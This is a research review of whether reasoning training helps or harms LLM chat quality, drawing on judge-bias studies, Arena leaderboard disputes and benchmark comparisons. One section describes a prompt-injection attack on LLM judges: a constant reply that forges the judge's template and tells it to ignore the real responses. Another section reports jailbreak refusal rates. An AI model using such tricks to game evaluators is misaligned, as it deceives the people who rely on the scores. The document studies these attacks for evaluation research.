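He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that studies often compare an LLM judge with the median of several raters but compare people with one another individually. This favors the LLM judge, because a median is steadier than any one rater and so easier to agree with. Higher agreement scores in such studies therefore don't show that LLM judges are better than people at judging. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others, LLM judges fell below the human baseline on all three software tasks they examined. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall than the older judges. Nobody has shown that the same holds for chat, but the flaw in the comparison isn't specific to software.

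Random disagreement affects a benchmark score less than it affects a single verdict, because it averages out over hundreds of prompts. Jha's six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers rated them. But their win rates shifted enough that two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5 percent chance of swapping places, and two checkpoints from one training run are often that close. A judge's consistent biases are a bigger problem because they don't average out over more prompts.

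### Length, formatting and tone

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses, and found it below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They caution that they used a single set of judging instructions. The low correlation could also hide a bias toward length, because the responses in each pair came from different models. If the wordier models were also the weaker ones, a judge's preference for longer responses could be offset by its preference for better ones.

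A better test changes only the responses. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using the Arena-Hard responses of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini compress each response as far as possible without dropping any factual claim, then judge the results. The score fell by 63 percent. GPT-4o-mini was also one of Norman and colleagues' judges, with a correlation of only 0.010. Heavily compressed prose is harder to read, so length can't account for the whole fall, but the near-zero correlation doesn't mean that a model can write less without losing points.

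In another test, Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each response to a false one, for example by turning "always" into "never". This lowered the score by 13 percent, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent. They also asked four judges to grade responses on five criteria and then overall. Across the models they compared, the overall grade had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

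These results are weaker evidence against the judge than they seem. The sarcasm ran through the whole response, but the false fact was a single item, so the judge may have missed the error rather than excused it. A judge might also form an overall impression first and then pick a style grade to match. The cause matters little to someone using the score, though, because a model that states falsehoods politely would lose few points either way.

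Judges have since become much better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but hardly any better at predicting which response people prefer. Norman and colleagues also tested theirs on *JudgeBench*, whose pairs have one objectively correct response. GPT-4o, from 2024, picked the correct response 67 percent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, picked it about 96 percent of the time. In predicting the MT-Bench votes, the same three models scored 83, 85 and 85 percent.

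The order of the responses also affects the best judges less. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first response almost exactly half the time. But the three smaller open models Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45 percent of comparisons when the responses were swapped, so each comparison still needs to be run in both orders. Style control doesn't correct for tone, which had the largest effect on the judge Feuer and colleagues tested.

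### A reply with no content

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every prompt. A simple attempt at persuasion, in which the reply claimed to meet every criterion, won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

The successful attack exploited the fixed template in which AlpacaEval gives the judge the prompt and both responses. The researchers wrote a reply that imitated this template. It contained a command to ignore the responses above, a new instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty responses. The judge compared these identical responses instead of the real ones and chose the first, which the fake template had labelled as the null model's. The researchers designed the reply to work with the order reversed too. They then added a string of gibberish to the front and refined it by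 trial and error on public prompts from outside the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Handwritten reply | With the added string | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction inflated the null model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 further, from 76.9 to 86.5 percent, because the model's reply was short.

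This result matters more for leaderboards than for research on transfer. Training on mathematics won't teach a model to forge a judge's template, and a researcher who read even one output would notice the forgery. But much of the three benchmarks' credibility came from their close correlation with Arena across ordinary models, and that correlation didn't protect them against deliberate attempts to raise the score by other means. Reward hacking is a milder form of the same problem.

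### Private testing at Arena

A developer can gain an advantage on Arena even though human voters wouldn't fall for a fake template. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used records of about 2 million votes and found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model under false names and publish only the result they liked. The paper counted 27 versions that Meta tested this way between January and March 2025, and 10 that Google tested.

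Choosing the best of several ratings produces a gain even if every version is equally good, because each rating includes some luck. If the ratings have a standard deviation of $s$, the highest of ten averages about $1.5s$ above the mean, and the highest of fifty about $2.2s$, so the gain is proportional to $s$. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers picked the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would turn an even contest into a 51.6 percent win rate, and adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

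The researchers also ran a test on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals of roughly 20 points either way overlap. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best result. Two different candidates for another release scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

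LMArena also denied favouritism. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It did promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

Collecting new votes corrects for a lucky score but not for tuning to voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating near the top of the leaderboard. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Comparing released models can therefore mislead research on transfer, since a developer can move a model far up or down the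 leaderboard by changing how it talks, without changing its ability to reason.

### Maths, code and length in a transfer study

Suppose a model wins 40 percent of comparisons on every kind of prompt, and training raises this to 60 percent on coding prompts only. Its overall win rate would rise to at least 51 percent on Arena-Hard, where more than 57 percent of prompts involve coding, but to only about 41 percent on AlpacaEval, where 6 percent do. MT-Bench lies in between, with 30 of its 80 questions in reasoning, mathematics and coding. If the average grade on those 30 alone rose from 6 to 8, the overall score would rise by 0.75, a large increase on that scale.

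The effect should be smaller on WildBench, which has a broader mix of tasks but still includes coding and mathematics. Arena's prompts are also not a neutral sample of what people ask. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, its visitors are disproportionately developers, and the share of mathematics and coding prompts has grown over time.

Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is evidence against putting too much weight on the choice of prompts. Perhaps models that are good at technical requests are also good at most others. Feuer and colleagues suspect instead that the judge responds to each model's style, which stays much the same from topic to topic. The experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't show how training on mathematics would affect a single model.

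Response length can make chat scores misleading in either direction. A model trained on examples thousands of tokens long may write longer final responses to ordinary requests and score higher for that reason alone. But reasoning training could also make a model terse or blunt, and tests by Feuer and colleagues suggest that a judge would then mark it down sharply, even if its advice were just as good. An apparent loss of chat quality may therefore be only a change in style, though users may mind that too. A convincing study would report response length excluding reasoning traces, and scores both with and without style control.

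### Correlations between task benchmarks and preference

Models that do well on task benchmarks also tend to do well with Arena's voters. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' scores on Arena with their scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena scores correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM.

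Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about −0.10 to 0.93. Including only leading models probably also lowers the correlations, since they tend to shrink when every model in the sample is good.

Even a precise and strong correlation wouldn't show that training a model on mathematics improves its conversation. Let model $i$ have a mathematics score $m_i$ and a chat score $c_i$, with

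$$m_i = g_i + u_i, \qquad c_i = g_i + v_i.$$

Here $g_i$ stands for everything that helps with both, such as the size of the base model, the quality of its training text and the developer's budget, while $u_i$ is the effect of mathematics training and $v_i$ the effect of chat training. Suppose that the three are independent and that $g_i$ accounts for 65 percent of the variation in each score. The correlation between the scores is then 0.65, but more mathematics training raises $u_i$, and so $m_i$, without changing $c_i$. There is no transfer, and the correlation arises entirely because developers with strong base models usually train them well for both purposes.

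In controlled training runs, Feuer and colleagues gave three supervised fine-tuned models a round of preference training with DPO. All three then scored higher on Arena-Hard but lower on tests of world knowledge. The best of them rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard, while its average on the knowledge tests fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a similar result for fine-tuning. It compares three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters, each trained for the same number of steps, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the examples drawn from Arena conversations. The win rate on Arena-Hard against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9. LMArena objects that this experiment used an LLM judge instead of human votes, so it can't show how much a model would gain on Arena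 itself. Both experiments trained for chat and measured knowledge, whereas this report asks whether gains on reasoning improve chat. Still, in both, the chat score rose steeply without the gain in knowledge that the correlation across models would predict.

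## What people prefer in blind comparisons and in use

OpenAI ran an early test of whether people prefer a thinking model when it released o1-preview in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time. The new model did much better on problems with checkable answers. Its first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, was 44.6 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o.

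OpenAI showed human trainers unlabelled responses from the two models to challenging, open-ended prompts in many domains. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics. They did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not suited to every use.

The gain seems to have stayed close to the skills OpenAI trained. But OpenAI did not publish the rest of o1-preview's training, so a weakness in writing could have come from less training on conversation rather than from the reasoning training. The prompts were also meant to be hard, so the test has little bearing on easy requests.

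Arena's voters were more favourable. The news site The Decoder reported that o1-preview entered the leaderboard in first place in every category, on just under 3,000 votes. It has kept much of its lead over GPT-4o. In scores from November 2026, Arena rates o1-preview at 1389 ± 5 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1346 ± 3, which means o1-preview would win about 56 percent of votes between them. It ranks higher even in creative writing. However, the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in March 2025 is rated at 1443 ± 3. GPT-4o writes no reasoning trace, yet OpenAI raised its rating by 97 points in under a year, more than twice o1-preview's lead over the May 2024 version. Some of that rise may reflect tuning to voters' tastes.

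### Expert prompts and general prompts

Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared many more models, using votes up to 1 December 2025. It covered 139 models with ratings of at least 1300, of which 42 were thinking models and 97 were not. For each model $i$, Arena calculated an "expert advantage",

$$A_i = R_i^{\text{expert}} - R_i^{\text{general}},$$

where the first rating comes from votes on expert prompts, the hardest 5.5 percent, and the second from votes on general prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking had 1545 on expert prompts and 1460 on general ones, so its advantage was +85. Grok 4.1 had 1440 and 1465, for −25. The median was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others.

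These medians don't show that people prefer thinking models. The expert advantage is a model's rating on expert prompts minus its rating on general prompts, so it shows only whether the model's standing improves when the prompts get harder, not how it does on general prompts alone. Suppose model A is rated 1400 on general prompts and 1415 on expert prompts, while model B is rated 1450 and 1441. Voters prefer B on both kinds of prompt, yet A has an advantage of +15 and B has −9. A model can also raise its advantage by getting worse at ordinary requests.

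Whether a median is positive or negative means little, since every leaderboard has an arbitrary zero point. Arena adjusted the expert scores to make the two scales comparable but did not describe how. Adding a constant to all expert scores would not change the 24-point gap between the medians, so the gap is more reliable than their signs.

Even that gap can't be attributed to thinking alone, because thinking models are newer on average, and newer models tend to do better with experts whether or not they use thinking. Model size also matters. Google had one of the widest gaps, with its thinking models at +16 and its non-thinking models at −29, but the second group includes the small open Gemma models, which scored between −33 and −70. Anthropic offers several of its models in both modes, and its averages were closer, at +35 with thinking and +16 without.

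Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with +85 without thinking and about +52 with it. This may be noise, because LMArena had added both versions to the leaderboard only five days before the cut-off, and expert votes accumulate slowly. A month after its own debut, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking had only 562 expert votes and a margin of error of ±26 points, according to LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). The two Opus versions had even fewer votes, so the 33-point difference between them is not good evidence that thinking hurt.

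### Everyday chat on Scale AI's platform

For ordinary requests, the SEAL Showdown leaderboard is more informative. Scale AI collected its votes in a chat application where people were already talking to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offered a comparison between that model and another, with both names hidden, and continued the conversation from the preferred response. Coding made up 12.4 percent of prompts and reasoning tasks 4 percent. Most of the rest were questions, small talk and requests for text, at a high-school or undergraduate level.

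Scale AI offered three Claude models both with and without thinking. In September 2025 all three scored higher without it:

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1067 | 1094 | −26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1039 | 1066 | −27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1033 | 1075 | −42 |

The margins on individual scores were 5 to 10 points. With gaps of this size, the thinking version would win 44 to 46 percent of votes against its counterpart.

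These scores probably make thinking look worse than it was. Scale AI's style control includes loading time, and its users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. The company suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful work. But a thinking model is slow because it is writing its trace, so if the trace improves the response, correcting for loading time also removes part of that improvement. Without any corrections, the clear deficit disappeared, but thinking still brought no consistent advantage. The two versions of Opus 4.1 shared second place, the two versions of Opus 4 shared sixth, and Sonnet 4 ranked fifth without thinking and seventh with it.

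Scale AI also used a language model to sort the prompts in head-to-head comparisons of the paired versions by difficulty. Thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to change the overall result. Thinking had little effect on easy and moderate prompts.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with Arena's expert study. For small gaps, the overall effect of thinking is roughly an average weighted by the share $h$ of difficult prompts:

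$$g_{\text{all}} \approx h\, g_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\, g_{\text{easy}}.$$

If a tenth of prompts are difficult, and thinking adds 30 points on those and nothing on the rest, the overall gain is 3 points. That would probably be too small to detect on a leaderboard with margins of 7 points. Thinking would also raise the expert advantage by 27 points, close to the 24-point difference Arena found between its two groups. Both findings can therefore be true of the same models, and they differ mainly because of the prompts. Education is an unlikely explanation, since 89 percent of Scale AI's users had at least attended college.

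### The same model with and without thinking

Arena now has enough votes on versions of the same model with and without thinking to measure the overall effect more precisely. In the 22 November 2026 ranking from Arena (2026), thinking adds 7 points to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table below lists these and other pairs, with the margins of error Arena published at about the same time. For models outside the top 15, scores are matched to names by rank, developer and price in the 18 November ranking from Arena (2026). The last column comes from LMArena's expert leaderboard of 5 November 2025. The margin on each gap treats the errors in the two scores as independent, so two margins of 3 combine to $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}$, or about 4.

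| Model | With thinking | Without thinking | Gap, all prompts, 2026 | Gap, expert prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1388 ± 4 | 1373 ± 4 | +15 ± 6 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1402 ± 4 | 1391 ± 4 | +11 ± 6 | +35 ± 19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1426 ± 4 | 1414 ± 4 | +12 ± 6 | +15 ± 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1450 ± 3 | 1448 ± 3 | +2 ± 4 | +27 ± 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1456 ± 3 | 1455 ± 3 | +1 ± 4 | +52 ± 44 |
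| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1474 ± 4 | 1470 ± 3 | +4 ± 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 1496 ± 3 | +7 ± 4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 1494 ± 4 | +7 ± 6 | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 ± 3 | 1459 ± 3 | +6 ± 4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1416 ± 7 | 1417 ± 6 | −1 ± 9 | +3 ± 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1425 ± 7 | 1422 ± 6 | +3 ± 9 | +15 ± 39 |
| Qwen3-235B, first version | 1375 ± 5 | 1402 ± 5 | −27 ± 7 | −13 ± 21 |
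| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 1400 ± 7 | 1422 ± 3 | −22 ± 8 | +16 ± 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1395 ± 7 | 1413 ± 7 | −18 ± 10 | +2 ± 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1369 ± 6 | 1399 ± 5 | −30 ± 8 | −16 ± 31 |

Across all prompts, the effects are small. With a rating gap of 7 points, the thinking version wins about 51 percent of votes against the non-thinking version. Alibaba's Qwen models do worse with thinking, but even with a gap of −30 points, the thinking version wins about 46 percent.

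These pairs address only part of the question of transfer. With Claude, the same weights produce both kinds of response, so both versions have had whatever reasoning training Anthropic gave the model, and the gap measures the effect of writing a trace before answering. If the training itself improved or damaged the model's conversation, it would move both scores together and the gap would not show it. For the last three Qwen pairs, Alibaba released the thinking and non-thinking versions as separate models, so the gaps combine the effect of the trace with any other differences in training.

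The expert column supports the explanation based on difficulty. Only three of its ten gaps exceed their margins, but in all ten pairs thinking looks better on expert prompts than on prompts in general. If difficulty made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme because the pairs aren't fully independent, since several come from the same developer, and because the two columns are a year apart.

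Expert prompts alone can't explain the gains of the newest Claude models. They make up 5.5 percent of the total, so thinking would have to raise Opus 4.6's score on them by about 127 points to raise its overall score by 7. Thinking must also help with some less demanding requests. A change in which votes are counted may explain part of the gains. Since May 2026, LMArena has included comparisons made in the middle of ordinary chats on its site, which tend to involve longer and harder prompts.

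The benefit also appears outside technical subjects. In the Arena (2026) category rankings, Opus 4.6 scores only 2 points higher with thinking in software, but at least 16 points higher in creative writing, where the thinking version has 1498 and the other falls outside the top 15, so it has at most 1482. Opus 4.7 gains 9 points in software and 7 in creative writing. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 both rank higher in creative writing without thinking. With thinking, Qwen3-Next-80B ranks 12 places higher in creative writing but 42 places lower in software. These category rankings come without margins of error, and a dozen places in the middle of the table can amount to very few points. Still, they don't support a simple rule that thinking helps with code and harms prose.

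### The reception of GPT-5

Votes on single responses can miss what people value in a model they use every day, as the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 showed on a large scale. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 sent each request to either a fast model or a slower thinking model. OpenAI presented it as a major advance in reasoning and coding, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu at the same time. Many users objected that GPT-5 was curt and cold compared with GPT-4o, and some described the change as losing a companion.

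Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that they could keep using it. Altman also said that a fault in the routing system had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. In mid-August, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5 to be warmer and friendlier.

The episode is good evidence that better reasoning does not ensure that users will like a model's conversation, but weak evidence that reasoning training made the conversation worse, because GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in its base model, chat training, and the length and tone of its responses. Much casual conversation went to the fast model, which answered without a long reasoning trace. Users had also lost a familiar product without notice, and those who complained were not a random sample. Some of what they missed may have been flattery, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o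 that April for being too agreeable.

Blind votes remove the effects of habit and of the sudden change. On Arena, GPT-4o's March 2025 version still leads slightly, with a score of 1443 ± 3 in November 2026, against 1435 ± 5 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 1427 ± 4 for GPT-5 Chat, the version tuned for conversation. In creative writing, GPT-4o ranks 92nd, GPT-5 Chat 138th and GPT-5 at high effort 163rd. That order was reversed on LMArena's expert prompts in November 2025, where GPT-5 at high effort scored 1460 ± 17, GPT-5 Chat 1441 ± 17 and GPT-4o 1418 ± 13. GPT-5 Chat also ranked first on Scale AI's everyday leaderboard six weeks after its release, but GPT-4o was not among the 13 versions ranked there.

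## Released reasoning models compared with the models they came from

Comparing a reasoning model with the checkpoint its training started from shows the effect of reasoning training more clearly than a vote between two finished products, which also reflects everything else the developer changed. Researchers can run this comparison themselves when both models are open. When the intermediate checkpoints are private, researchers depend on the few developers who publish scores for each stage. Most of the models below have 7 to 70 billion parameters, though DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

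### Four maths-trained models and their starting points

Bhaskar and colleagues tested chat quality in four open models whose developers had trained them mainly on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. Their own models, trained to reason about chat requests, scored higher on average, and they concluded that skills learned from checkable problems do not carry over to chat. But that comparison shows only that training on chat is better for chat than training on mathematics. Finding out whether the mathematics training helped or hurt requires comparing each model's chat score with its score before that training.

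Two of the four models started from ordinary base models. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Llama-3.1-8B by reasoning SFT, and an academic group made SimpleRL-Zoo-7B from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. OpenThinker2-7B, from the OpenThoughts project, started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematics in its pretraining. Bhaskar and colleagues give no chat scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the change in chat quality between it and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is unknown.

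| Model | Creative Writing v3 | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Mean of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 30.2 | −87.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | −28.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.0 | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 39.1 | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | −19.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 53.2 | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
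| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 68.4 | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 27.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.1 | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | −2.4 |

On the mean of the three chat benchmarks, SimpleRL-Zoo gained 36 points over its base model, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 35. Gains of this size are easy to get from a base model. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on about 6,000 general prompts, with responses but no reasoning traces. The tuned Llama model reached a mean of 7.1, slightly above R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. The tuned Qwen model reached 12.0, below SimpleRL-Zoo's 16.3. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore taught the Qwen base model to answer requests at least as well as a small amount of instruction tuning did, except in creative writing, where SimpleRL-Zoo scored 53.2 and the instruction-tuned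 model scored 61.9.

The same two models score lower on average than the developers' own assistants, SimpleRL-Zoo by 6.8 points and R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 3.5. The average exaggerates SimpleRL-Zoo's gap because WildBench's scale is twice as wide as those of the other two benchmarks, which gives it double weight. With all three on a 100-point scale, SimpleRL-Zoo is about 4 points behind.

OpenThinker2 is the most informative case because it could already hold a conversation before its reasoning training. It lost 6.4 points on WildBench but gained 10.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 7.5 on Arena-Hard v2 and 18.6 in creative writing. Better mathematics and coding could explain the Arena-Hard gain but hardly the other two. However, a stronger model wrote OpenThinker2's training examples, including the final responses, so OpenThinker2 may have picked up that model's writing style along with its reasoning. Its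 WildBench score may then have fallen because judges using the benchmark's checklists noticed unmet needs that a judge working from a general impression would overlook, but there is no breakdown by task to confirm this.

Bhaskar and colleagues also gave OpenThinker2 their own chat training, which raised its mean on the three benchmarks to 31.0. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly, without training it on mathematics first, it reached 39.2. The second model also had a warm-up on 6,000 general examples, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that the mathematics helped prepare the model for chat training.

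### Similar mathematics, very different chat

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) gives results for many older models on the same set of tests, so larger reasoning models can be compared with assistants from the same family. The table adds WritingBench, a writing test that a judge model grades out of 10. Each cell lists the assistant's score first, then the reasoning model's.

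| Assistant → reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 → 50.4 | 30.1 → 17.6 | 52.8 → 51.1 | 4.57 → 5.42 | 75.0 → 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15.2 → 69.7 | 68.3 → 48.0 | 55.8 → 54.2 | 5.93 → 6.03 | 81.0 → 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 18.8 → 72.6 | 74.5 → 60.8 | 54.6 → 55.0 | 5.90 → 6.13 | 79.5 → 72.5 |
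| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 18.8 → 79.5 | 74.5 → 89.5 | 54.6 → 82.4 | 5.90 → 7.86 | 79.5 → 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2 → 79.8 | 85.5 → 92.3 | 74.0 → 85.5 | 6.49 → 7.71 | 86.1 → 83.3 |

The three distilled models score 12 to 20 points lower on Arena-Hard than the models they came from, and about the same in writing. The losses are surprising because more than half of Arena-Hard's prompts involve programming, and the distilled models are much better at it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 54.5, compared with 26.4 for the original. Weaker programming ability therefore can't explain the losses. The remaining possible explanations are the way the distilled models present their answers and worse performance on the non-technical prompts.

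The sharpest contrast is between the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They are only 7 points apart on AIME but 29 apart on Arena-Hard and 27 apart in creative writing. Alibaba trained QwQ with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then added a shorter round for general ability that relied partly on a reward model. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on its distilled models. A model that is strong at mathematics can evidently be either good or mediocre at chat, depending largely on the rest of its training.

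These comparisons still leave much uncontrolled. DeepSeek built the three distilled models in the table from base models, not from the assistants they are compared with. The results also depend on the benchmark. R1-Distill-Llama-8B trails its counterpart by 12.5 points on the original Arena-Hard but leads by 1 point on the second version, which Bhaskar and colleagues ran with style control.

### Helpfulness and refusals

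In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared four distilled models with the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. The four were OpenThinker in two sizes, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and s1.1-32B, which was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. The researchers ran MT-Bench and IFEval, and also measured how often each model refused plainly harmful requests (StrongReject) and harmful requests disguised to get past its safety training (WildJailbreak).

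They then repeated the tests with thinking switched off, by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning trace directly after the prompt. Each cell below lists the starting assistant's score, then the reasoning model's score with thinking, then its score without thinking.

| Reasoning model | MT-Bench | IFEval | Refusals, plain requests (%) | Refusals, disguised requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
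| OpenThinker-7B | 7.94 / 7.33 / 7.38 | 67.8 / 34.2 / 33.3 | 95 / 37 / 80 | 11 / 12 / 14 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 8.32 / 8.16 / 8.03 | 77.3 / 54.2 / 37.3 | 95 / 46 / 89 | 13 / 6 / 9 |
| s1.1-32B | 8.32 / 7.98 / 7.91 | 77.3 / 37.3 / 42.3 | 95 / 49 / 65 | 13 / 5 / 11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8.11 / 8.03 / 7.33 | 89.8 / 76.9 / 63.2 | 96 / 89 / 99 | 20 / 28 / 89 |

All four models scored lower on MT-Bench after reasoning training, even though many of its questions are technical. But some of the losses are too small to trust. Zhao and colleagues report two scores for OpenThinker-7B in the same mode, 7.33 in one table and 7.58 in another, and OpenThinker-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost less than that 0.25 difference. The study's other tests of helpfulness use answers or constraints that can be checked by rule, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover open-ended dialogue. The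 study's evidence that chat quality fell is therefore much weaker than its evidence that the models got worse at following instructions.

The losses on IFEval are far larger, from 13 to 40 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning traces that cover the content of a request with too little attention to its format. In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B planned five suitable steps but added the word "the" to a closing phrase that the user had specified exactly.

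Refusals of plainly harmful requests fell from 95 percent to between 37 and 49 percent in three of the models, but by only about 6 points in R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The difference may be due to training data, because DeepSeek included general requests, whereas OpenThinker and s1.1 were trained almost entirely on reasoning problems. A preprint of the study, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), also reports results for QwQ-32B and the full DeepSeek-R1. Both refused about 95 percent of plainly harmful requests and scored above 8.5 on MT-Bench, higher than any assistant in the study. The preprint gives no starting scores for them, but their results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning training damages an assistant.

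### Shortening the trace or switching it off

A reasoning model could do worse at chat because its weights have changed or because it writes a trace first. Switching off the trace helps to separate these explanations. On MT-Bench, none of the four distilled models matched the score of the model it came from when answering without a trace, and three scored slightly or clearly lower than they had with one. On IFEval, only s1.1 improved noticeably without a trace, and it remained 35 points below its starting model. The losses therefore seem to come mostly from the changed weights. However, these models had no training in answering without a trace, so removing it may itself have lowered their scores.

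Refusals followed a different pattern. OpenThinker-32B refused 46 percent of plain harmful requests with thinking and 89 percent without, compared with 95 percent for its starting model. It had kept most of its ability to refuse, but refused less often when it wrote a reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether traces written in response to disguised requests were unsafe. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, they found that 79 percent of unsafe traces led to an unsafe response, compared with 43 percent of safe ones.

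That model went from refusing 28 percent of disguised requests to refusing 89 percent. Its starting model had refused only 20 percent, so the jump isn't a recovery of earlier behaviour. Both tests count every refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Without scores on harmless requests that look suspicious, we can't tell how much of the improvement users would welcome.

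Zhao and colleagues also tried shortening the traces by having GPT-4o summarise each one and the reasoning model respond from the summary. They report that this consistently made the models more helpful, but their table shows mixed results on IFEval. s1.1 rose from 37.3 to 54.2 and QwQ-32B gained about 2 points, while OpenThinker-32B fell from 54.2 to 47.9 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B from 75.6 to 70.8. No model's MT-Bench score changed by more than 0.16. GPT-4o may also have improved the reasoning while condensing it. With the summaries, s1.1 scored 69.6 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, up from 43.8 and slightly above its starting model's 67.1.

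In another experiment, the researchers cut traces off after a fixed share of their length, from 10 to 90 percent. The full trace rarely gave the best score on a benchmark. But the best setting varied by benchmark, and the highest of eight scores will often be higher than the full-trace score by chance alone.

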